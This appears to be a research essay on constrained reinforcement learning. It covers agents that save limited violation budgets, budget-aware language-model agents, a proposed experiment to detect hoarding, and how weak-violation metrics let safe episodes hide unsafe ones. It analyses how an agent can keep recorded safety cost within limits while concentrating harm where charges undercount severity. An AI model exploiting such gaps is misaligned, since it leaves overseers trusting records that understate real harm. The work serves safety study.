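*Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the question of timing. It studies agents that incur a cost for every action, as an investor pays a fee for every trade. Its method, LICRA, trains one policy to propose an action and a second to decide whether the agent should carry it out or do nothing. The agent should act only when the expected reward from acting, minus the cost, is at least as high as the expected reward from waiting.

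The paper also covers an agent that can act at most $n$ times. The method adds the number of remaining actions to the state and penalizes the agent if that number falls below zero, as Sauté RL does with cost. Mguni and colleagues prove that the best policy depends only on the ordinary state and the number of actions left. The ten-step model in which hoarding is optimal is a special case with $n = 1$ and rewards that vary at random. The paper treats this limit on actions only in theory. An experiment could have shown whether a trained agent learns the rising and falling thresholds.

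In Mguni and colleagues' one experiment with a budget, a simulated car has limited fuel. Accelerating and braking use fuel in proportion to their strength, and the car receives a large penalty if it runs out before reaching its destination. Their algorithm, LICRA, learned the task, while most of the other algorithms learned nothing. Constrained policy optimization matched it in some runs but learned more slowly and less reliably. Mguni and colleagues think the others failed because random exploration used up the fuel too soon, whereas LICRA could also explore by doing nothing.

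The results show the car's reward over the course of training but not where it used its fuel. The failures are still informative, because an agent that uses up its budget early in every training episode never learns what it could have done with that budget later. An ordinary learning algorithm could therefore fail to learn to save the budget, even if saving is the optimal policy.

Another experiment by Mguni and colleagues produced behavior that looks a lot like hoarding. A car on a single-lane road loses speed unless it accelerates. It passes through three zones that penalize it for driving too slowly, and the penalty is larger in each successive zone. An acceleration of strength $a$ has a cost of $K + a^2$, where $K$ is the same for every acceleration. As the researchers raised $K$, the car prioritized the zone with the largest penalty and drove too slowly in the others more often. They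 averaged the results over five training runs.

If the zones come in that order along the road, the car would appear to hold back early and act when it matters most, but it has no budget to save. Coasting through the first zone doesn't reduce the cost of accelerating in the third, so the car only has to compare the benefit of each acceleration with its cost. A memoryless Lagrangian agent with a fixed multiplier would make the same kind of choice. The experiment shows that agents can learn to be selective when acting has a high cost, which is necessary but not sufficient for hoarding.

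An agent may also wait because its environment will carry it part of the way to its goal. In a small grid world from the same paper, wind pushes the agent diagonally towards its goal during the first part of the route, and each move the agent makes costs 1. The best plan is to do nothing for two steps and then make a single jump to the goal. The reward at the goal never changes, but waiting saves the agent the cost of unnecessary moves. Mguni and colleagues used this task to check that their learning rule converges, and didn't report the route the agent took.

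### Small and large allowances

Carrara and colleagues describe their agents' behavior at different budgets in more detail than most researchers do. Their policies can plan to save some of their expected-cost budget for later, but they don't gain budget when the cost they incur happens to be lower than expected.

In one task, a simulated car drives behind slow vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. It earns more reward for driving faster and incurs cost whenever it is in the oncoming lane. The budget limits the average share of an episode that the car may spend in that lane.

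- With a budget of 1, it moves into the oncoming lane immediately and drives as fast as it can, swerving to avoid traffic.
- With a budget of 0.2, it sometimes overtakes the vehicle in front but promptly returns to its own lane.
- With a budget of 0, it stays in its lane and drives slowly.

The car with the middle budget seems to use it sensibly, for overtaking rather than for cruising in the oncoming lane. But these descriptions come from recordings of example drives, and Carrara and colleagues don't report when in an episode the car overtakes. A car that stayed behind a slightly slow vehicle because it expected to meet a much slower one later would be evidence of hoarding. Control was also imperfect. Averaged over ten training runs with 150 test drives each, the car with a budget of 0 still spent about a tenth of its time in the oncoming lane, because the neural network underestimated the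 cost of its actions.

The other main task is a telephone booking system that needs three pieces of information from a caller, such as the area and price range of a restaurant. The system can ask a question aloud, but it misunderstands the answer 60 percent of the time. It can instead ask the caller to type the answer on the keypad, which avoids errors but annoys the caller, who then hangs up 25 percent of the time. The system earns a reward for a fully correct booking and incurs a cost if the caller hangs up. Each call lasts up to ten turns.

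Carrara and colleagues show one call at each of two budgets. With a budget of 0, the system never asked for keypad input and kept repeating questions aloud until it ran out of turns, without completing the booking. With a budget of 0.5, it asked questions aloud for the first four turns and then asked for keypad input on the answer it was least sure of. It asked for keypad input again in the seventh and ninth turns, each time after the caller rejected its summary of the booking. The caller hung up at the last request.

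This is the only episode printed in these studies that shows when each risky action happened, and the risky actions do come late. The system may have been saving its budget, but a simpler explanation is that it gained information during the call. At the start it had no answers, so it couldn't tell which one needed correcting. By the fifth turn it had a confidence score for each, which made a keypad request more useful. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the system rough answers and confidence scores at the start. If it still waited several turns before using the keypad, saving would become more plausible.

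The limit applies to average cost across calls, so a single call can exceed it. In this call, three keypad requests bring the chance that the caller hangs up to $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58 percent, which is above the budget of 0.5. The system can still satisfy the limit because it doesn't need three requests in every call. In 1,000 test calls for each of six training runs, its average cost stayed within every budget that Carrara and colleagues tested.

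In a third, simpler task, how well an agent handled its budget depended on how its training data was collected. The agent chooses between a risky corridor with high rewards and a safe one with low rewards. When Carrara and colleagues collected the data with an agent that only pursued reward, most of it came from the risky corridor, and the resulting policy did badly with small budgets. When they instead drew the starting budget for each data-collecting episode evenly from the whole range, the policy did well at all budgets. As the budget grew, this policy gradually shifted from the safe corridor to the risky one by randomizing between them.

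### Language-model agents told what they have left

Researchers have also started to train language-model agents with explicit budgets for tokens, tool calls or steps. Using up these budgets does no harm in itself, but an agent that can manage a token budget over many steps could probably manage a safety budget in the same way.

The largest comparison is *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, from researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford. They trained the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open model. They ran most of their tests in AppWorld, where the agent writes code over many turns to complete a person's requests in simulated phone and web apps.

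Without further training, the models made poor use of the displayed balance. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37 percent of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19 percent. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents still often went over budget. Like the pendulum agents without a penalty, they received their balance as input but were not penalized for overspending. The agents improved much more when their reward depended on staying within budget.

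The researchers compared ten such rewards, along with training on task success alone. For six of the ten, the table shows the average gap between the reward's success rate within budget and the best rate any of the ten achieved at the same budget.

| Reward | How it treats spending | Average gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual | Penalizes how often and how far the agent overspends | 2.92 |
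| Gate | Gives no reward if the agent overspends | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Penalizes all spending from the first action | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Applies a penalty that grows as the agent overspends | 3.82 |
| Gate-Neg | Gives −1 if the agent overspends | 6.00 |
| Trunc | Stops the training episode at the limit | 7.56 |

The difference between Gate and Gate-Neg shows how a penalty can create a safety buffer. Suppose an agent is running low on tokens, and continuing would give it a 30 percent chance of finishing the task within budget and a 50 percent chance of overspending. Under Gate, continuing is worth 0.3 and giving up is worth nothing, so the agent should continue. Under Gate-Neg, continuing is worth $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so it should give up with some of its budget unspent. Much as this calculation suggests, agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often but completed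 fewer tasks. The researchers suspect that the penalty made them hesitant near the limit.

Linear-Cost makes unspent budget valuable in itself, because the agent gets less reward for the same result if it uses more budget, with a reduction of 0.5 for using all of it. An agent trained this way has a reason to conserve budget even on its last step, so unspent budget isn't evidence that it was saving for something. Under Gate, leftover budget is worthless, so an agent should spend it if doing so helps at all.

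The trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when they had larger budgets and when tasks were harder. With budgets of 10 steps, agents trained with three of the better rewards made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. Agents trained only on task success made about one call per step at any budget. A step counts as one unit however many calls it contains, so the budget-trained agents did more with each unit when they had fewer units. If a safety budget counted each violation as one unit, whatever its size, the same habit would favor fewer but larger violations.

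Much of this behavior carried over to budgets that the agents hadn't trained with, and to ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. The agents had therefore learned more than a fixed schedule for each training budget. They sometimes planned their spending in their written reasoning.

The study couldn't have detected hoarding. An agent earns a single reward at the end for completing the whole task, so it never has to choose between a modest gain now and a larger one later. It may keep some tokens for the final steps, but only because it needs those steps to earn the reward. The study also can't show how much the agents relied on the running balance, because it didn't test agents without one, and an agent given its total budget could count its own steps. The instructions also advised agents to combine their tool calls, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect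 of this advice from that of the displayed balance. Most of the comparisons between rewards are based on one training run each, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

### A test for hoarding

A direct test for hoarding would combine the earlier comparisons, which distinguish hoarding from behavior that looks similar, in a single task. The researcher could then change the later reward, the remaining budget and the risk of accidents one at a time.

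A small version could have ten steps and two offers. On the first step, the agent can commit a violation that uses one unit of budget and earns 0.5. On the ninth, it can commit another that uses one unit and earns $L$. In some episodes, an accident may use up one unit on the tenth step. The agent knows from the start both $L$ and whether an accident is possible. The limit applies to every episode, neither reward nor cost is discounted, and leftover budget disappears at the end.

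The optimal choice on the first step is then as follows.

| Balance | $L = 0.1$, no accidents | $L = 0.9$, no accidents | $L = 0.1$, accident possible | $L = 0.9$, accident possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | accept | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | accept | accept | accept | refuse |
| 3 | accept | accept | accept | accept |

An agent with one unit and no risk of accidents is hoarding if it accepts when $L$ is 0.1 and refuses when $L$ is 0.9. If it refuses at $L = 0.1$ only when an accident is possible, it is keeping a safety buffer. An agent with two units should hoard only if an accident is possible, because it then has to reserve one unit and can spend only the other. A merely cautious agent would refuse in every condition, and one that ignores the future would accept whenever it had a unit left.

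The researcher would place a trained agent at the first step many times, change one of these quantities and record how often it accepts. If the researcher changes only the displayed balance, recording just the next choice would be best, since the display might soon stop matching the agent's later costs.

The training has to give the agent a fair chance to learn hoarding. The agent should practice with every combination in the table. The better offer should come first in some episodes and second in others, and the steps on which the offers appear should vary. Otherwise the agent could learn to act late without comparing the two rewards. Some episodes should also begin just before the second offer with the budget intact, so that the agent learns what reward it can get by using its budget before it has to learn to save it. This would help avoid the problem that seems to have made most of the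 algorithms fail in the fuel experiment.

Saving raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.9 in the most important case, so a learning algorithm should be able to detect the benefit. If agents still accepted the first offer, that would be reasonable evidence that this kind of training doesn't readily produce hoarding. But the researcher would need more than the usual three to five training runs, because testing one agent on 100 episodes measures that agent precisely but provides little information about what another run would produce.

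The second offer can also show whether an agent has come to value the budget for its own sake. Suppose the agent reaches the ninth step with one unit left, no accident is possible and $L$ is only 0.01. A refusal would suggest either that the agent values the budget for its own sake or that it can't distinguish such a small reward from zero. Repeating the test with $L = 0.2$ would help to show which explanation is right.

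Researchers could adapt an existing task, such as the three-zone road from Mguni and colleagues, instead of building a new one. They could replace the cost of each acceleration with a fixed number of accelerations, and move the largest penalty from zone to zone. A car with one acceleration left should use it early if the first zone has the largest penalty, and coast if the last one does. Since the car's speed carries over between zones, they would have to space the zones far enough apart that an early acceleration doesn't help in a later one.

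For a language-model agent, the task would need separate rewards for separate pieces of work, unlike the single reward in AppWorld. In a simulated office, the researcher could let the agent skip a required check once per day. The agent could use this to save a little time on a routine order in the morning, or keep it for the afternoon, when it might rescue a large order. The agent would read about both orders at the start, and the researcher could edit the number of skips allowed in the text it sees. The agent's written reasoning might help explain why it refused to skip a check, but the main evidence would be whether its morning choice changes with the value of the afternoon order.

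## When the saved violation is the most harmful one

An office agent that can skip one check per day would do best to save the skip for the largest order. But if the check is meant to catch mistakes, a missed mistake would also do the most damage on that order. Skipping a check uses one unit of budget whatever the order's size, so the recorded cost would be the same as for a routine order.

More generally, the argument that saving can make an agent more harmful goes as follows:

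1. An agent with a limited budget saves it for the violations that earn the most reward.
2. The *charge* for a violation, which is the amount it subtracts from the budget, doesn't fully reflect the harm it does.
3. Among violations with the same charge, those that earn more reward tend to do more harm.
4. Saving therefore leads the agent to commit more harmful violations, while its recorded cost stays within the budget.

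### Ten steps with unequal harm

In the ten-step model, the agent can commit one violation per episode, and the reward for each available violation is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose every violation still uses one unit of budget, but a "grave" violation, with a reward of at least 0.9, does 50 units of harm, while a "minor" one, with a lower reward, does 1 unit. The agent's reward doesn't include the harm.

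An agent that takes the first violation it meets does grave harm in 10 percent of episodes, so its mean harm is $0.1 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 1 = 5.9$. The optimal saver starts with a threshold of 0.850 and lowers it from there, so it accepts any grave violation it meets. It sees 4.6 violations on average, including the one it accepts, and each has a 10 percent chance of being grave. It therefore does grave harm in 46 percent of episodes, and its mean harm is

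$$0.46 \times 50 + 0.54 \times 1 = 23.5$$

The best policy under an expected-cost constraint does even more harm. It accepts every violation worth more than 0.9 and no others, so all its violations are grave.

| Policy | Recorded cost | Mean reward | Episodes with grave harm | Mean harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the first violation | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 5.9 |
| Saves optimally | 1 | 0.861 | 46% | 23.5 |
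| Optimal under an expected-cost limit | 1 on average | 0.95 | 65% | 50 |

The policy in the last row has a fixed threshold and never saves budget, so the argument applies even to an agent that doesn't hoard, as long as it is selective about its violations. This matters because no experiment has clearly shown a trained agent hoarding budget, whereas the car from Mguni and colleagues did learn to save its effort for the zone with the largest penalty.

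The effect is stronger in longer episodes. With a hundred steps, the agent that saves its budget optimally does grave harm in about 99 percent of episodes, while an agent that takes the first violation still does so in 10 percent. A larger budget makes the agent less selective. With ten units for ten steps, it takes every available violation, and only a tenth of them are grave.

### Charges that miss some of the harm

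Charges that don't fully track harm are easy to find. The delivery robot uses one second of budget for each second in the aisle, whether the aisle is empty or full of people at a shift change. The navigation robot from He and colleagues incurs the same cost just inside the safety distance as in a near-collision. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) call it unsafe to count every action by a language-model agent as one unit if this undercounts the irreversible ones.

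But inaccurate charges alone don't make saving harmful. Suppose one violation in ten is still grave, but the grave ones are a random tenth rather than the most rewarding tenth. The saver then does as much harm on average as an agent that takes the first violation. If the grave violations are instead those with rewards below 0.1, the saver takes one only if it reaches the last step with its unit unspent, so saving prevents most of the harm.

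| Violations that do 50 units of harm | Mean harm, first violation | Mean harm, optimal saver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of at least 0.9 | 5.9 | 23.5 |
| A random tenth | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Reward below 0.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 |

The charges are equally inaccurate in all three rows. Saving can quadruple the harm, leave it unchanged or cut it by more than three quarters, depending on how harm is related to reward.

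### Whether more rewarding violations do more harm

One reason to expect this is that larger actions often have both larger benefits and larger harms. Skipping the check on a large order saves more time than skipping it on a small one, but it also risks more money. If both violations use the same amount of the budget, an agent seeking the most reward will tend to choose the more harmful one.

Reward and harm can also have a common cause. At a shift change, the corridor may be crowded, which makes the aisle a more valuable shortcut, but the aisle is crowded then too. A third reason is that designers tend to permit actions that are clearly useful and harmless, so the useful actions that still count as violations may be more harmful than average.

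The relationship can also be weak or go the other way. If cleaners close the corridor at night, the aisle is the only way to make a delivery, and nobody is in it. Skipping a check on an order from a trusted supplier might save a lot of time at little risk.

This premise is an empirical claim about a particular task and its charges. A designer could test it in simulation by comparing the reward and harm of violations with the same charge. The comparison should include violations the agent chose not to commit, because those it committed will mostly have high rewards.

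### The case for saving

Designers set a budget above zero because they accept that some violations are worthwhile. If an agent may commit only one violation, they presumably want it to be the one that does the most good. In the ten-step model, the saver earns 72 percent more reward from its unit than an agent that spends it at the first opportunity. If all violations do equal harm and the reward reflects what the designers value, saving is a better use of the budget.

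Saving a violation can be justified even when it adds harm, since the benefit may be worth it. Crossing the aisle at a shift change might endanger more people than crossing at night, but could still be right if the robot is carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped. In the version of the model where the most rewarding violations are grave, saving adds 0.361 units of reward and 17.6 units of harm. It would be justified if the designers thought one unit of reward was worth at least 49 units of harm.

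Engineers have built planners that deliberately save permitted risk for where it is most useful. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) give the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent over a whole race. Driving close to the wall saves a lot of time at a corner but little on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the permitted risk at the corners. Ono and Williams call this *risk allocation*.

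Their planner limits the probability of failure over a whole mission to $\delta$. It gives each step $t$ a share $\delta_t$ of this risk, with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \leq \delta$$

The probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the probabilities for each step, so the mission stays within its limit if every step stays within its share. The planner works out the shares as follows:

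1. Give every step an equal share.
2. Find the best path that leaves a large enough safety margin at each step for that step's share.
3. Where the path doesn't touch the margin, reduce the share towards the risk that the path actually involves.
4. Divide the freed risk among the steps where the path does touch the margin, and plan again.

Repeating this never makes the plan worse, but it may not find the best allocation. Control researchers are still developing the idea, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

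Ono and Williams tested the planner on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the floor of Monterey Bay, with at most a 5 percent chance of hitting it. An older method that spread the risk evenly kept the vehicle 99.3 meters above the seafloor on average, with almost no chance of a crash. Their planner lowered the average to 55.2 meters, with a 3.7 percent chance of a crash. It took much of that risk at points such as the top of an underwater mountain, where staying low made the most difference to the path.

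This is a good result if every crash is equally bad, for example if any crash would destroy the vehicle and do no other damage. The constraint limits the probability of a crash but not its severity. If there were a coral reef on top of the mountain, the planner would still take much of its allowed risk there and keep the total within 5 percent. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how tides and currents move the vehicle.

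### Quotas and private information

Economists offer a different argument, that budgets can make an agent reveal what it knows. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005), two people vote on a series of issues, and each cares strongly about half of them on average. If they voted on a single issue, both would claim to care strongly to get their way. If they vote on many issues and may claim to care strongly about only half, they do best to save those claims for the issues that matter most to them.

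Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that such quotas get close to the intended outcome as the number of decisions grows. A quota sometimes forces people to misreport because their true preferences don't match it exactly, but the fraction of misreports shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the paper, but the main theorem still holds with a looser bound.

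The theorem assumes that preferences are independent across people and decisions, that the utilities of separate decisions add up, and that the designer knows how often each preference occurs. If the decisions happen over time, the participants must also be patient. The intended outcome has to be efficient for the participants, meaning that no other rule would make one of them better off on average without making another worse off. This definition excludes harm to anyone else, so if the robot is the only participant, a rule that gives the robot what it wants is efficient even if it harms the forklift drivers.

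Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, identify exactly which rules a quota can achieve when the designer's goals may differ from the agent's. The rule must be *cyclically monotone*, meaning that the agent can't gain by swapping its reports between cases. Suppose a designer wants a violation in case $A$ but not in case $B$, and the agent would gain $g_A$ or $g_B$ from it. The condition is then

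$$g_A \geq g_B$$

If the agent would gain more in case $B$, it can report each case as the other and still meet the quota.

A limit on opioid prescriptions can therefore work even if a doctor would otherwise prescribe too many, as long as the doctor agrees about which patients need them most. The quota can still work if it is slightly wrong. If a doctor chooses among three medications for many patients, and the quota underestimates the need for one by 1 percentage point, fewer than 2 percent of patients get the wrong medication.

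In the ten-step model with grave harm, designers who care about harm would want the agent to choose minor violations, but the agent gains more from grave ones, so the condition fails. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that when it fails, no scheme based only on the agent's reports can achieve the intended rule, even over many decisions and with payments to the agent. The designer would therefore need some independent information about harm.

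*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) studies designers who don't know exactly how the agent's preferences differ from theirs. One example is a school that lets a teacher assign grades. If both want better students to get higher grades, the school can protect itself against a wide range of biases by fixing how many students get each grade. Fixing only the average grade works if the teacher is equally lenient or strict with everyone. But a teacher who likes extreme grades could reach the required average with many A's and many D's.

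A limit on total safety cost has the same weakness, because it doesn't control how unevenly the cost is spread. For the teacher with extreme preferences, Frankel recommends fixing the variance of the grades as well as the average. A safety designer could similarly limit the sum of squared charges, which would count one large violation more heavily than several small ones with the same total. This would still require charges that reflect severity.

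*Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) extends quotas to repeated decisions by fixing the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action. An earlier thesis, *Contracting over actions* (Frankel, 2011), shows that these quotas are optimal when the designer can't check the agent's information or punish it afterwards, if the agent's preferences don't depend on the circumstances. Such an agent gains the same from a violation on any occasion, so it has no reason not to use its allowance where the designer prefers. The result doesn't apply to a hoarding agent, which gains more from a violation on some occasions than on others.

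The disagreement about saving is therefore mainly about the third premise, that more rewarding violations do more harm than their charges reflect. Someone who defends saving can accept that agents are selective and that charges are often crude. Being selective is an advantage if the most rewarding violations are also the ones the designers would choose, but if those violations do extra harm that neither the reward nor the charge includes, an agent that is better at saving will do more of that harm.

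### Charging for severity

One remedy is to make each violation use an amount of budget equal to its harm. In the ten-step model, a grave violation then uses 50 units and a minor one uses 1, so an agent with a budget of 1 never has enough for a grave violation. It still saves its budget for the best minor violation it can get, and on the first step it refuses any worth less than 0.750.

Under the original flat charge, the agent could cause up to 50 units of harm in an episode, so a harm-based budget of 50 is a fairer comparison. With that budget, the agent commits minor violations at almost every opportunity, because together they earn much more reward than a single grave one.

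| Charge and budget | Mean reward | Mean harm | Most harm allowed per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat charge, budget 1 | 0.861 | 23.5 | 50 |
| Charge equal to harm, budget 1 | 0.761 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Charge equal to harm, budget 50 | 4.05 | 9.0 | 50 |

With the same limit on harm, accurate charges let the agent earn almost five times as much reward while doing less than half the harm on average.

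The benefit depends on distinguishing grave violations from minor ones. Suppose the budget is 1 and the system mistakes a tenth of grave violations for minor ones. An agent that takes the first violation that fits its budget does grave harm in 1.1 percent of episodes, compared with 4.6 percent for the optimal saver. Both figures are much lower than before, but the saver is still about four times as likely to do grave harm, because the grave violations mistaken for minor ones are the most rewarding ones that fit its budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler warn that charges that are too low go unnoticed, since the recorded total still looks safe.

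Raising every charge as a precaution doesn't solve this. If the designer can't tell minor violations from grave ones and charges 50 for each, a budget of 50 again allows exactly one violation of either kind. The saver then does grave harm in 46 percent of episodes, as it did with the flat charge. Lowering the budget below 50 would rule out every violation, including the useful minor ones.

If the system determines a violation's severity only afterwards, an agent with one unit left can commit a grave violation and end up 49 units over budget. The record is then accurate, but the harm has already happened. To prevent the harm, the system needs to predict severity before the agent acts.

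### Capping each violation

Accurate charges limit the total harm but don't prevent the agent from saving for one grave violation. Suppose grave violations earned 10 instead of just under 1. With a harm-based budget of 50, the agent would refuse every minor violation until the last step, since accepting one would leave it with 49 units, too few for a grave violation. It would commit a grave violation in 65 percent of episodes, and the recorded cost of each of those episodes would be exactly 50.

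A *per-act cap* prevents this by forbidding any single violation whose charge exceeds a set limit. With a cap of 10, the agent could still use its budget for minor violations but could never commit a grave one. The cap is useful if 50 units of harm at once are worse than 50 separate harms of one unit each, for example because people can recover from small accidents but not from a large one. If the two are equally bad, the cap reduces the agent's reward without a matching benefit.

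A cap relies on the same charges as the budget, so it does nothing under the flat charge, where grave and minor violations both count as 1. It also can't catch a grave violation that the system has mistaken for a minor one. A cap doesn't limit the total either, so an agent could commit many violations just below the cap or split a large action into several smaller ones. A designer therefore needs both a cap and a budget, and a way to recognize when several small actions make up one large one.

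A cap also blocks some of the exceptions that designers would most want. A cap low enough to keep the robot out of the aisle at every shift change will also keep it out when it's carrying the defibrillator. Letting a person approve violations above the cap would allow for such emergencies, if that person can judge the harm more accurately than the charge reflects it and can respond in time.

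## Offsetting a violation in one episode with restraint in another

If the delivery robot's limit is an average of 10 seconds in the aisle per round, a round with 2 seconds makes up for a round with 18, even if the offset is unplanned.

This can happen for three reasons. The learning algorithm may keep swinging between low-cost and high-cost policies. A finished policy may have uneven costs because some rounds are harder than others. Or the agent may track its total cost across rounds and stay out of the aisle in one round so that it can spend longer there in another. Only an agent that tracks its total can hoard budget across rounds, though the other two cases can produce the same costs.

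### Weak and strong violation

Researchers measure offsetting by comparing two sums. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy used in episode $k$ and $J_C(\pi_k)$ its expected cost. After $K$ episodes with a limit of $d$, the sums are

$$\text{Weak}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right), \qquad \text{Strong}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(J_C(\pi_k) - d\right)^{+}$$

*Weak violation* adds the differences with their signs, so an episode below the limit cancels one above it. *Strong violation* adds only the positive differences. (Both names use "violation" for cost above the limit, not for a costly act.)

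Here are four episodes with a limit of 10.

| Episode | Expected cost | Difference from limit | Weak violation so far | Strong violation so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | +5 | 0 | 13 |

The weak violation ends at zero, as it would if every episode had cost exactly 10. The strong violation is 13 and cannot decrease.

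The order of the episodes also matters if the engineers check the running total after each one. The order in the table passes every check, but 18, 2, 15, 5 fails after the first episode. A limit on the running total therefore requires the robot to show restraint before it exceeds the budget in a later episode, while a limit on the final average also lets it exceed the budget first and make up for it afterward.

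Both sums use expected costs, so neither reflects how costs vary between rounds under the same policy. Suppose the robot uses one policy with an expected cost of 10, and its four rounds happen to cost 2, 18, 5 and 15. Both sums are zero, although the strong sum would be 13 if the engineers calculated it from the actual costs.

A researcher can't tell from those four costs alone what produced them. Stopping training helps, because an oscillating algorithm then leaves a single policy with a fixed expected cost. If the costs still vary, the researcher can edit the balance carried over from earlier episodes, which should affect only an agent that tracks it.

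### Learning algorithms that oscillate

In the earlier example with one choice per round, the Lagrangian method's average cost alternated between 20 and 0. If each batch counts as one episode, the weak violation after 1,000 episodes is zero and the strong violation is 5,000.

The update rule explains why the weak violation stays small. Each update leaves the multiplier at or above $\lambda_k + \eta(C_k - d)$, where $C_k$ is the average cost in batch $k$. Adding up $K$ updates and rearranging gives

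$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - d) \leq \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}$$

In the example, the multiplier never rises more than 0.1 above its starting value and $\eta$ is 0.01, so the signed sum never exceeds 10. But the inequality doesn't limit how far any single batch can exceed the cost limit. No policy reduces its cost in order to lower a later multiplier, so this isn't saving either.

Efroni and colleagues found the same gap in the guarantees for four algorithms that learn in an unknown CMDP. Two of them use linear programming to work out how often to take each action in each state while staying within the limit. Their strong violation grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. The other two are Lagrangian methods, for which Efroni and colleagues prove a $\sqrt{K}$ bound only on weak violation, where good episodes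 can offset bad ones. They call this offsetting "error cancellations".

Regret can cancel across episodes in the same way. *Regret* is the difference between the reward of the best policy that satisfies the constraint and the reward of the policy being evaluated. A policy that breaks the constraint can earn more than the best policy that satisfies it, and its negative regret then hides a shortfall in another episode when the two are added.

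Efroni and colleagues call the weaker guarantee an important deficiency of Lagrangian methods, and believe it comes from the methods themselves rather than from their proof. Linear programming avoids the problem but requires too much computation when there are many states, which is one reason Lagrangian methods are more common in practice.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, partly closed this gap. Their algorithm replaces the fixed price per unit of cost with a penalty that steepens as expected cost rises. With one constraint, the policy maximizes

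$$J_R(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\left(\left[\lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right]^{+}\right)^2$$

In the one-choice round, this stops the swings almost immediately. With $\lambda = 0.45$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the best policy crosses with probability 0.75, so its expected cost is 15. The multiplier then rises to 0.5, and the best policy crosses with probability 0.5. The expected cost stays at 10, so the total strong violation is 5 however long training lasts.

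In an unknown CMDP, the algorithm has strong bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$ on both violation and regret. It requires a known policy that stays strictly within the limit, such as driving a race car very slowly down the middle of the track. It begins by repeating this policy to learn about the environment. These cautious episodes do not offset later violations, because the strong measure counts them as zero violation.

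A year later, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know a safe policy in advance, although one must still exist. Its method gives the policy a small bonus for acting randomly and shrinks the multiplier slightly at each update, which together damp the swings. Primal-dual algorithms adjust the policy and the multiplier together in small steps, and this was the first one with a proof that average strong violation goes to zero.

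However, the proven rate is slow. The bound on strong violation grows as $K^{0.93}$, so halving the bound's average per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a $\sqrt{K}$ bound.

In their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues also tested whether cancellation happens in practice. They generated a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward conflict with safety because the constraint would otherwise be too easy to satisfy. They tried six settings for each algorithm and averaged the results of the best one over five runs.

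The standard primal-dual and dual methods from Efroni and colleagues kept swinging above and below the limit, while the swings of the new versions died down. Changing the learning rate of the standard methods made the swings faster or slower but not smaller. Müller and colleagues conclude that the strong violation of the standard methods grows linearly, even though the plotted totals might seem to level off. The standard methods did better than the new ones on weak violation, so a researcher who reported only that measure would have preferred algorithms that keep exceeding the limit.

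A strong bound also limits the number of bad episodes. If the strong violation is 200 after 10,000 episodes, at most 20 of them used a policy with an expected cost 10 or more above the limit. The bound doesn't guarantee that every episode is safe. Müller and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee this in an unknown CMDP without further assumptions, because it can't identify an unsafe action before that action has been tried.

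### Why saved margin doesn't count under the strong measure

Later work has improved these bounds. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* by Zuo, Wang and He (2026) lists several methods with strong bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$, including one from *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024). Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, keeps the total strong violation nearly constant however long training lasts, but its bound on lost reward is looser, at order $K^{5/6}$.

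FlexDOME sets its cost target below the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as it learns. Earlier methods also used margins, but their proofs show only that the total margin offsets the total error. That is enough only for weak violation, which lets episodes under the limit cancel episodes over it. Suppose that in four episodes, estimation errors put the policy's cost 4, 3, 2 and 1 above its target. A constant margin of 2.5 offsets the total error of 10, but the first two episodes still exceed the limit by 1.5 and 0.5. Margins of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have the same total and keep every episode within the limit.

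| Margin in each episode | Total margin | Weak violation | Strong violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The total margin is 10 in both rows. With a constant margin, the last two episodes have more than they need, but the excess can't make up for the shortfall in the first two. FlexDOME therefore schedules the margin to shrink no faster than the errors.

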